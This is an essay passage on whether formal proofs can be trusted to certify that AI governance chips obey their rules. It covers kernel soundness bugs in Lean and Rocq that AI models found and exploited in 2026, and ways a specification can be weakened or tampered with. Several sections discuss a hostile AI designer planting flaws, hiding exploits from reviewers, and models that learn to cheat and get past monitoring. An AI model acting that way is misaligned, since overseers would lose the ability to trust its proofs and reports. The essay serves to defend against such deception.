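In the older method, used by LCF and the HOL provers, only a short core program can create a theorem. Robin Milner designed the programming language ML to enforce this. ML lets a program allow only a few chosen functions to produce values of a given type, and in these provers theorems are such values. For example, one function takes the theorems "*A* implies *B*" and "*A*" and returns the theorem "*B*". HOL Light, a very small descendant, has ten such functions for its inference rules, and three axioms, in a core of about 400 lines of OCaml. It normally keeps the theorem but no record of the steps used to prove it.

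Lean and Rocq write out the whole proof as an expression, called the proof term, and their kernels check its type. Anyone can export the term to a file and recheck it with a different program. These kernels are larger. Lean's official one has several thousand lines of C++, and Rocq's has well over ten thousand lines of OCaml.

Part of the extra code deals with inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Lean's kernel generates the matching induction rule from this list, and users can apply the rule without proving it. The proof about the licence meter relied on such a rule. In HOL Light, the same rules are theorems proved from the axioms.

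Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean and Rocq put far too much in the kernel. Borrowing a phrase from Bertrand Russell, he calls it theft to build induction and recursion into the kernel instead of constructing them from a few axioms. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot cause a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Paulson also thinks that stored proof terms waste memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a prover's own kernel failed to detect. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

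This is persuasive for a cooperative author, but the comparison changes if the author is hostile. An HOL Light proof is normally a program, so rechecking it means running the designer's code in the same process as the kernel, with only the protected type separating them. OCaml has functions that bypass its type system, so people would have to screen the program for them. A proof term is only data, so the kernel can check it without running the designer's code. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), lists this isolation among the main advantages of proof terms.

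A checker with a small kernel can also be isolated from the prover. Metamath stores proofs as files of small steps and has a checker of about 300 lines, and HOL Light can be made to log every rule it applies. Circuit proofs need little beyond bits, whole numbers and induction, so people could insist on both a simple logic and a stored proof for a governance chip.

### The bugs of 2026

Rocq had a history of soundness bugs before people began using AI to look for them. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a Lean kernel written in Lean, attributes these bugs to the many interacting features in Rocq's kernel. It adds that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its entire release history. That record partly reflects how hard people looked for such bugs.

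In March 2026, Stérin's team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False, with tips from experts. The model found seven in Rocq and some in alternative kernels for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A kernel uses temporary variables for assumptions it makes while checking a proof, and no finished definition may contain one. Lean's kernel failed to enforce this rule for one kind of definition. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's page on that release, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, and people who checked exported proofs were safe.

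Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's file contained no placeholders, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Kumar knew that the disproof was false and used it to publicise a company that relies on a rival checker, Candle.

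The bug in the official kernel concerned nested inductive types, where the new type appears inside an existing one, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To generate the induction rule, the kernel makes its own copy of the list type, specialised to trees. Some existing types take an argument that none of their contents mention. The kernel's copy left out any such argument, and the kernel never checked it, so an author could put a meaningless expression there and derive False.

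Nanoda did check that argument, but the week-old copy had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of a record's type when an expression extracted a field from the record. Kumar's file exploited both bugs with one expression, which the official kernel skipped and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

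On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of False. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after this report and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit works even against Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest author, and urges users to update nanoda too.

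Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the front end, which turns source text into proof terms, rejects the meaningless argument. The file bypassed the front end by sending its declaration straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting the features that make this possible. De Moura calls the idea misguided because a hostile author can also write the compiled proof file directly, so the kernel itself has to reject bad terms.

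After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and by 1 August his findings had led to six more repairs, some of them for harmless mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), which covers the 10 August release, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five, the Collatz bug and one of Selsam's, can also be exploited with exported proofs.

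Another of Selsam's discoveries required the attacker to arrange a coincidence. A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Lean's test never confirmed a false equality, but it could miss a true one. For example, it might confirm *A* = *B* and *B* = *C* but fail to confirm *A* = *C*. To save time, the kernel also grouped expressions it had found equal and treated any two members of a group as equal without testing them. Whether the kernel treated *A* and *C* as equal therefore depended on what it had compared before.

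This matters even though *A* and *C* really are equal, because the kernel makes some comparisons twice. When it generates an induction rule, one pass works out which arguments the rule requires and another works out how to compute with them. If the kernel treats *A* and *C* as equal in the first pass but unequal in the second, the two halves of the rule disagree. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an exploit in which one half expects four arguments and the other supplies three, a mismatch that can be used to prove False.

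The attacker could switch the answer between passes because the kernel consulted the groups only when two expressions had the same hash. The exploit contains constants chosen so that two different expressions share a hash in the first pass but not in the second. An honest proof would almost never contain such a collision, so years of ordinary use could easily pass without one, but a capable AI can search for one.

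The release of 10 August still had this bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the repair, released on 21 August, which replaces the groups with a plain list of past answers. *Lean 4.33.1* also mentions that an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from Selsam's report. The repair left the gap in the equality test itself open. On 3 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote with some hesitation on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, that the latest test version of Lean had closed that gap.

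The August release also fixed a bug that was also in nanoda. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, two "equal" proofs, one containing a 0 and the other a 1, would yield 0 = 1. Before an extraction, the kernel simplified the type of the expression to check whether the expression was a proof. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as a non-proof and allowed the extraction, when it should have rejected the file. The developers corrected the check, then had to correct an old copy of it elsewhere in the kernel. Selsam again supplied an exploit that OpenAI's internal models had written.

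Some faults were in the software beneath the kernel. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a file could overflow a 32-bit counter and corrupt the kernel's memory, and old versions of an arithmetic library could return wrong results. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a fault in Lean's string functions, outside the kernel, to make Lean appear to accept a tiny proof of that theorem.

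An advisory from Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz exploit that "this is going to keep happening", because AIs are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

The faults were mistakes in programs, and none revealed a contradiction in Lean's logic. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the lean4lean kernel, had expected this. In a conversation in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), he distinguished the claim that the kernel accepts only what Lean's logic permits from the claim that the logic is consistent. He worried more about the first, because a big program leaves much room for trivial errors. This is fairly good news for governance chips, since people can repair a program without changing the logic in which they wrote their specification.

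### Running several kernels

Two governments that each run their own kernel already have some protection, and they could run many more. But an attacker can defeat several kernels by exploiting a different bug in each, as long as a single file triggers them all. The Collatz file showed this four months after de Moura wrote, in March 2026, that an attacker would have to exploit the same bug in every kernel.

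Three of the exploits allow a comparison of the kernels.

| Exploit | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | accepted | accepted by a week-old copy, rejected by the current one | affected |
| Hash collision | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Extraction from a proof | accepted | accepted | probably rejected |

Each kernel was vulnerable to at least one exploit, but a government that ran the current versions of all three would probably have rejected every file. Nanoda also rejected the proofs that exploited the mistakes Selsam had found by 1 August. This weakens the objection to independent checkers that Paulson published on 30 July, but doesn't remove it, because people and AI systems found these bugs by looking for them and tried nanoda only afterwards.

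How much another kernel helps depends on whether kernels fail independently or from a shared cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five kernels has a 10% chance of containing a flaw the designer can exploit, and that the designer can always combine such flaws in one file. If the flaws are independent, all five kernels fail with probability 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a shared cause that defeats all five together, the probability becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, which is about 1 in 100, or a thousand times as high. A sixth kernel would reduce the independent part to 1 in a million but leave the total at about 1 in 100.

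The real probabilities are unknown, but shared causes clearly exist. One is that a checker can be based on another. Carneiro derived lean4lean from the C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". This is why lean4lean's code for inductive types had the Collatz bug. Programmers can also make the same mistake separately, as the extraction bug in both the C++ and the Rust kernel suggests. An AI model that writes several kernels may likewise make the same mistake in each.

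The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test site for proof checkers. In February 2026, according to the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), it had five checkers. By late November it had 36, in languages that included Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. The Arena runs each one on 97 invalid proofs, and 15 of the 36 rejected them all. Six others accepted the same invalid proof about a nested inductive type. Judging by their names, four of those six form two pairs of closely related programs. The 36 checkers therefore provide much less assurance than 36 independent ones would, and a hostile designer would submit an exploit that is not yet among the tests.

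Governments could reduce the shared risk without adding more kernels of the same kind. The simplest way is to forbid language features that circuit proofs don't need. An acceptance procedure that rejected every file declaring a nested inductive type would have stopped the Collatz exploit, even if no one had known about the bug.

Breitner's tool from August, described in *Riemann con leche* (2026), goes further. It rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves the type's rules as ordinary theorems. This is close to the honest toil that Paulson recommends, except that a program does the tedious part. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

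A government could also ask for a second proof of the same theorem in HOL Light, whose logic and code have little in common with Lean's. An AI designer could supply it with little effort, but people would have to write the specification in both languages and make sure the two versions mean the same thing.

Finally, each government could keep one kernel secret. The designer can test its submissions against the public kernels in advance, but not against a secret one. The other side doesn't need to trust a secret kernel, because it can only reject proofs, and the government that runs it can point to the rejected step so that everyone can examine it.

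### Kernels with their own proofs of correctness

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but cannot show that none are left. Lean's developers therefore turned to proof, which people would also demand of the chip's designer. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced in October that Lean now comes with con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

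By the theorem, every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. That is, one can interpret the collection's expressions as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. False is not true in any model, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it.

Consistency is enough for a limit like the licence meter's. If a circuit could exceed the limit, some finite sequence of inputs would make it do so, and anyone could prove the violation by computing the circuit's states one after another. A proof that the circuit never exceeds the limit would contradict this computation, and together they would yield False. A consistent logic that can carry out the computation therefore contains no proof that a faulty meter is safe.

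The proof of con-leche assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that translating this family of type theories into set theory takes the usual axioms plus a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. Set theorists have studied these cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, so a hostile designer would have a better chance of success attacking almost anywhere else.

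The proof also covers only con-leche's Lean source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still cause con-leche to accept a false proof. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. If both programs check a file, a compiler bug could let a false proof through only if it affected both Lean and Rust.

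Con-leche is also practical. On mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In the Arena, it accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, though it declined to judge three of them and a few valid ones. When it declines a proof, the designer has to rewrite it, but nobody is put in danger. People used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November. However, Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel's logic, and Breitner has to copy each change into con-leche and patch its proof. Governments would do better to stick with one version.

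### Does it matter that Lean checks its own checker?

Con-leche's consistency proof is itself a Lean proof, and the official kernel checked it. That is the program whose bugs made con-leche necessary.

This circularity is unlikely to hide an accidental error. Con-leche would have to contain a soundness bug, and its consistency proof would have to trigger a bug in the official kernel at exactly the place needed to conceal it. The official kernel's known bugs required very unusual input, such as a meaningless argument that the front end would have rejected or an engineered hash collision. An author trying to write a correct proof would almost certainly not produce such input by mistake.

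A malicious AI that writes a kernel and its proof could deliberately plant a flaw in the kernel and use an exploit in the official kernel to "prove" that the flaw is absent. Nothing suggests that Claude did so, and Breitner supervised the work closely. But Claude models also proved every circuit in the CircuitProver tests, so they are plausible designers of a governance chip. If the same family of models wrote the checker and designed the chip, trusting the chip would again require trusting its designer. At a minimum, someone with no connection to the designer should write the checker or rewrite it from scratch.

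They can also check the consistency proof with other programs. The Arena's valid tests include a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, which is apparently this proof, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it, including nanoda. An exploit hidden in the file would have to work against all 27, which is much harder than exploiting the official kernel alone. Some of these checkers are related, though, so again they add less assurance than their number suggests.

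Another verified kernel may follow soon. Carneiro has been working for years on a proof that lean4lean implements Lean's logic correctly. The proof did not yet cover inductive types when the Collatz bug appeared, and de Moura thinks that finishing that part would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the whole proof within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it. Lean4lean's proof is also in Lean, so relying on it is still circular. Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that Paulson calls "the ultimate", avoids this problem because its correctness proof is in HOL4.

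Breitner tried and gave up an approach that may suit governments better than mathematicians. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a small proof system for set theory, built on the LCF model. Only the small system would have to be right, because if the modified nanoda made a mistake, it would fail to produce the justification. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of mathlib. Breitner found it too inefficient for practical use and moved on, but slowness matters much less for a single chip design.

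### Would reviewers notice a false proof?

People who read the file may also catch a false proof that the kernel accepts. In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether this would help. The first wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to discover, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss the proof. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a misleading statement of the theorem.

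The specialist who expects this to happen works on formal methods and cybersecurity. His main argument is that AI companies reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and this kind of training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. A model that learns to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring could probably deceive human reviewers too. He wonders whether cheating in training led OpenAI's models to some of the bugs they reported. His experience in security also makes him doubt that anyone can find every bug, since attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips.

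His opponent writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He agrees that more bugs will turn up and that some AI will exploit them, but he thinks exploits are fragile, because an exploit has to look normal under every inspection and Lean gives experts many ways to inspect a proof. For instance, when someone writes the crucial declaration of the Collatz file back out as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel. Experts can automate that test for every declaration in a file. A kernel exploit also has to pass through the exported file, which is only data, so they can examine it without running any of the attacker's code. He worries most about volume, because AI can hide a small exploit in a hundred million lines.

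His side seems stronger on fragility to the extent that people investigate. The Collatz disproof drew attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem, yet three days passed before Gopinathan traced it to the kernel. A false proof that a governance chip obeys its rule would give reviewers no reason for suspicion, because that is the result they asked for and expect. They would have to inspect the file routinely, with every probe they can automate.

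That routine is not yet common even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had applied the tests systematically.

As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI system try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, though he had seen publicity stunts that gave that impression. He is well placed to notice such attempts, but a successful exploit would go unnoticed. His observation is also less reassuring for a governance chip than for mathematics, because a company or government that wants a secret way around the limit can ask an AI to exploit such bugs. In 2026, models found them within days when people asked.

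People can rerun stored proofs on every new kernel, and a false proof that passed one year may fail the next. By then the chips would be in data centres, so the governments would need to agree before deployment on what happens to a chip whose proof fails.

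## Tampering with the specification

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but even a bug-free kernel can't confirm that the statement means what its readers think it means. If the specification that people approved is weaker than the rule they had in mind, the designer can submit a correct proof that a chip meets the specification, even though the chip breaks the rule.

A mistake can also make a statement too strong, which is less dangerous. In the Xena post on AI-generated Lean code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n*. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Nobody can prove it, and the failed attempts would soon reveal the mistake. When a statement is too weak,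 the mistake is harder to notice because the proof still succeeds.

The designer may have helped draft the specification or supplied some of its definitions. Or it may have had no part in the drafting and only found a mistake that people made.

### Bending the licence meter's specification

Property S of the licence meter limits the accelerator to 1,000 ticks between valid licences. A designer could keep the wording of Property S and weaken the definition of "valid".

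In one common family of schemes, a signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. The test divides by *s*, uses the result and the licence's hash to compute a point on a curve, and accepts the signature if the point's first coordinate equals *r*. Both numbers must be at least 1. If the definition omits this requirement, the test can accept a signature in which both are 0, whatever the licence contains. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean sets the answer to 0 so that every division has a result. The computation then ends at the curve's zero element, which software often stores with a first coordinate of 0, matching *r*. Java's signature check had essentially this fault until Oracle repaired it in 2022.

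A chip that follows the faulty definition refills its counter for anyone who sends a message with an all-zero signature. The accelerator can then run for 1,000 of every 1,001 ticks without the authority ever issuing a licence. S is still true, because these messages are valid licences under the faulty definition, and the four-row proof needs no change.

An assumption can do even more damage if it contradicts another. Suppose one engineer writes that the reset signal is 1 at tick 0, so that the registers start at zero. Another, working from a different document, adds that the reset signal is 0 at every tick while the chip is in service, and counts tick 0 as in service. S now covers only input sequences that satisfy both assumptions. There are none, so S is true of every circuit, including one that never switches the accelerator off. The proof takes only two lines, because the reset signal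 is both 1 and 0 at tick 0, and a contradiction implies anything. A reader would spot this in a ten-line specification, but in one of several thousand lines the two assumptions may be far apart, and each looks sensible alone.

Other assumptions could hold in principle but fail in practice. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Programmers had argued that it was correct for integers of unlimited size, but many programming languages use fixed-size integers, which can overflow. Paulson proved in 1999 that the internet encryption protocol TLS was secure, yet researchers have broken TLS about once a year since then, sometimes with timing attacks. A protocol model that omits how long each computation takes can't rule out timing attacks.

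The licence meter has a fault of this sort even with the correct definition of a signature. S counts ticks between arrivals of valid licences, and a reader naturally assumes each arrival is a new licence. An owner who records one licence can send it again every 1,001 ticks and run the accelerator indefinitely. People could fix this by putting a serial number in each licence and requiring the chip to refuse any number that isn't higher than the last.

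### What the reader sees on the screen

Randy Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) separates the question of whether a file contains a proof in the given logic from the question of whether the theorem means what people claim. A kernel checks only the first. To answer the second, people read the theorem, usually as text that the prover's printer has generated from an internal formula.

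Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, called a prover Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed, and showed with examples that many provers were not. In the HOL logic, for instance, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. A printer that omits the types shows both as *x*, so a reader may mistake a trivial statement for a strong one. Kubota, in a mailing-list message about this work, notes that Wiedijk took the role of a malicious user to find such cases, which is also the right role for testing a governance specification.

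Lean specifications can be tampered with in similar ways. *FRO's new verifier* (Rute and Böving, 2025), a discussion among Lean users about checking AI-written proofs, lists changing a symbol's meaning locally as one of the known exploits. If a file redefines "≤" for tick counts so that it is always true, then "*used* ≤ 1,000" still looks normal but allows any number of ticks.

Adding an axiom is cruder, since a designer that can add one can simply assume the theorem it wants. The acceptance procedure rejects new axioms, but a few have legitimate uses, and people may be tempted to make exceptions. For example, Lean's native_decide command saves time by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) warn in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have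 led to proofs of False.

Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, is an honest proof that relies on an added axiom. According to Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), about 600 separate HOL Light sessions proved some 23,000 inequalities, and the main session then assumed them as a single axiom. A special routine checks that the other sessions did prove them, so a reader of the final theorem has to trust that routine as well as the kernel.

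### How often formal statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to measure AI provers. Counting copies and later versions, the collections had 13 variants with about 10,000 problems. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about places where Lean's arithmetic may surprise a mathematician, such as 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. Of these findings, 398 had a mechanical certificate of a real defect, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that nothing satisfies. Half of the 398 were axioms, all in one collection, ProverBench. The totals are not an error rate, because a flawed problem counts again in every variant that contains it.

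Many of these problems are exercises translated in bulk, and a governance specification would get far more care. But it would also be much longer and describe something nobody had formalised before.

A more worrying case in the same paper is Problem 124 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the weakness until Aristotle found a trivial proof. This required no deception, because a search for any valid proof tends to find whatever flaw makes the statement easiest to prove. A hostile designer would search in the same way and could then pad the proof to make it look less trivial.

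Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested how small a change to a specification can be enough for proof checkers to accept a proof of the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number *n* from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, *p* and *q*. Karazoupis replaced the equation *p* + *q* = *n* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but with Lean's natural numbers the subtraction gives 0 whenever *p* + *q* is no larger than *n*, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every *n*. All six kernels in an online version of Comparator accepted the proof. In an independent calculation for 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

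The kernels worked correctly, and using sixty of them would have given the same result. An engineer could easily write something similar about the licence meter by requiring that the remaining allowance, 1,000 − *used*, never fall below zero. The allowance is a natural number, which cannot be below zero, so every circuit meets the requirement.

Verified software can still contain errors when its proofs are sound. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across many computers, all with machine-checked proofs. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about files or networks, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools. None was in the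 verified protocols.

A 2026 experiment had a similar outcome. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then attacked it for a weekend without being told about the proofs. Sixteen programs fed it more than 105 million malformed inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code but led to two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive headers, which had no theorems about it. The other was in Lean's own runtime, where adding 24 to an enormous array size made the total overflow to a small number, so the program reserved far too little memory.

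This is encouraging about proof as a method, because the parts the theorems covered held up. But the main theorem is weaker than it sounds, since a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. Random inputs also find accidental flaws, whereas an untrusted designer can read the specification and deliberately place a flaw just outside what it covers.

### Fixing the statement in advance

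*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends different precautions against honest mistakes and deliberate attempts to mislead. Comparator, described on Lean's *Comparator* page, is for the second case. The people who want a proof write a challenge file containing the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. The designer returns a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the results as plain data. It then confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, are the same in both files. Finally, it checks the axioms the proof uses against a permitted list and checks the proof with Lean's kernel.

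Comparator stops a designer from changing a definition, a symbol or the list of axioms after people have approved the challenge. The designer's version must match the approved one symbol for symbol. The core of the comparison took only 176 lines of code in October 2025. People must not compile the designer's file before they run Comparator, because the file could contain code that alters the challenge.

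Everything then depends on the challenge file. In the Goldbach experiment, the person trying to mislead had also chosen the statement, so Comparator compared a bad statement with itself. Böving, who developed Comparator, says that generating the challenge automatically from an untrusted AI's work is "an easy trap for correctness".

A challenge can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and the Comparator page warns that solvers can abuse this. Suppose someone asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a blank *X* and requiring a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to *X*. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step.

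The circuit for a governance chip doesn't exist when people write its specification, so they might make the mistake of letting the designer say which wire carries the signal that enables the accelerator. The designer could then name a wire that connects to nothing and prove that this wire obeys S. To prevent this, people have to fix the name and purpose of every external connection beforehand, and check after manufacture that the accelerator is attached to the right one.

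Adams proposed proof auditing, a human counterpart to Comparator in which an independent expert examines a finished formal proof without relying on the reputation of the team behind it. The expert confirms that the files reproduce the theorem, traces the definitions behind it, looks for inconsistent axioms and considers whether the display could mislead. Adams found that the three largest formal proofs of the time had received little or no independent scrutiny, including Flyspeck, which had taken about 20 person-years and run to half a million lines. Auditors of a governance chip would not need to read the proof, but they would have to read every definition behind the theorem, both as the kernel receives it and as the printer displays it.

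### The Riemann hypothesis as a model case

Buzzard reduces examining an AI-generated Lean proof to four questions. In November 2026, people answered all four for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day of its release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) record what they did.

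| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Used the definition already in mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Wrote a separate challenge file that imports only mathlib, and compared it with the proof using two independent tools |
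| Is the proof valid? | Ran several kernels on the exported data and confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms |

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals 0) has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement takes one line in mathlib, so a reader who trusts the library's definition of the zeta function needs only a minute to see what Alpöge's proof establishes. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 mathlib files in use were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies. Without that check, someone could have changed the definition of the zeta function unnoticed while leaving the one-line statement intact.

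The same tools would be enough to answer the last three questions for a governance chip, but the first is much harder. Mathematicians have agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says since 1859, and mathlib's definition was in place before anyone had a proof to check against it. No government has a vetted formal statement of a rule on AI chips, and no library defines a valid licence or a training run.

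Some mathematical statements are closer to the chip's situation because they depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

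That inference is reasonable for a classification, since a wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list and made the theorem false. It doesn't apply to a limit on a chip, because an error in the specification can easily make the limit too loose, which makes a proof easier to find.

### Testing the specification before using it

People can test a specification on circuits they know are bad. For each circuit, they look for a sequence of inputs that satisfies the assumptions but makes the circuit break the requirement. If one exists, the specification rejects the circuit, and anyone can replay the inputs to see why. If a bad circuit satisfies the specification, the specification needs repair. The table shows the results for four bad versions of the licence meter.

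| Bad circuit | S as intended | S with the faulty signature test | S with the impossible reset assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never subtracts from the counter | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Has a secret input that refills the counter | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| Accepts an all-zero signature | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Accepts the same licence twice | accepted | accepted | accepted |

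A column with no rejections suggests impossible assumptions. The last row shows the replay problem in S itself. The third row helps only if someone thought of the all-zero signature, and this method is limited by its need for someone to think of each bad circuit. People can ask several AI systems to propose bad circuits, even if some of those systems are untrustworthy, because an unhelpful suggestion wastes only the time taken to try it.

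A more direct defence against impossible assumptions is to require a proof that they can be met. The simplest proof is an example sequence of inputs that satisfies all of them. No such sequence exists for the reset assumptions, so this requirement would expose the fault at once. A single example isn't enough, however. An idle chip can satisfy the assumption that no licence ever arrives, but that assumption would hide every fault in the handling of licences. Whoever writes the specification should therefore list the situations that matter, such as a licence arriving while the counter is above zero or two licences arriving in a row, and require an example of each.

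They can also prove facts that ought to follow from the definitions. For a signature test, they could prove that the all-zero signature never passes and that a signature made with the correct key always does. Mathlib's definitions have had much of this testing because so many later theorems depend on them.

### Who writes the specification

These tests don't settle who writes the first draft of the specification when the designer understands the chip better than its reviewers do. Rute expects many challenge files to contain mistakes, and he was thinking mainly of mathematics.

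Whoever writes the specification can reduce the designer's advantage by describing only what happens at the chip's external connections. S covers licences, ticks and the enabling signal, so a person can judge it without knowing how the circuit counts. The *used* variable and the invariant are part of the proof, so the designer can choose them freely.

Assumptions are harder to protect from tampering, because the designer may ask for them with an apparently good reason. It might report that no circuit can satisfy the specification unless people assume that two licences never arrive within ten ticks of each other. Engineers often make such requests, and a reviewer who knows less than the designer can't easily tell a necessary assumption from a convenient one. The reviewer can ask for proof that no circuit could comply without the assumption. Governments can also give the original specification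 to AI systems from other makers. If one of them returns a circuit with a valid proof that it meets that specification, the assumption was unnecessary.

Two rival governments could each write a specification from the same treaty text and require the chip to satisfy both. An extra requirement can't loosen the others, so a gap in one version does no harm if the other covers it. Each requirement has to keep its own assumptions, because if the governments pooled them, an impossible assumption in one version would let any circuit satisfy both. If the two versions conflict, no circuit will satisfy them, and the governments will learn that they had read the treaty differently. Writing two versions takes little extra work and protects against a slip or a planted weakness in one draft, but it doesn't help if both teams overlook the same thing or used the same AI model to write their drafts.

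AI can also review a specification against the ordinary-language rule. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was much better at detecting missing requirements than mistranslated ones. So many false alarms would be a burden across thousands of benchmark problems, but experts could investigate every alarm for a single treaty, as long as the reviewing model has no connection to the designer.

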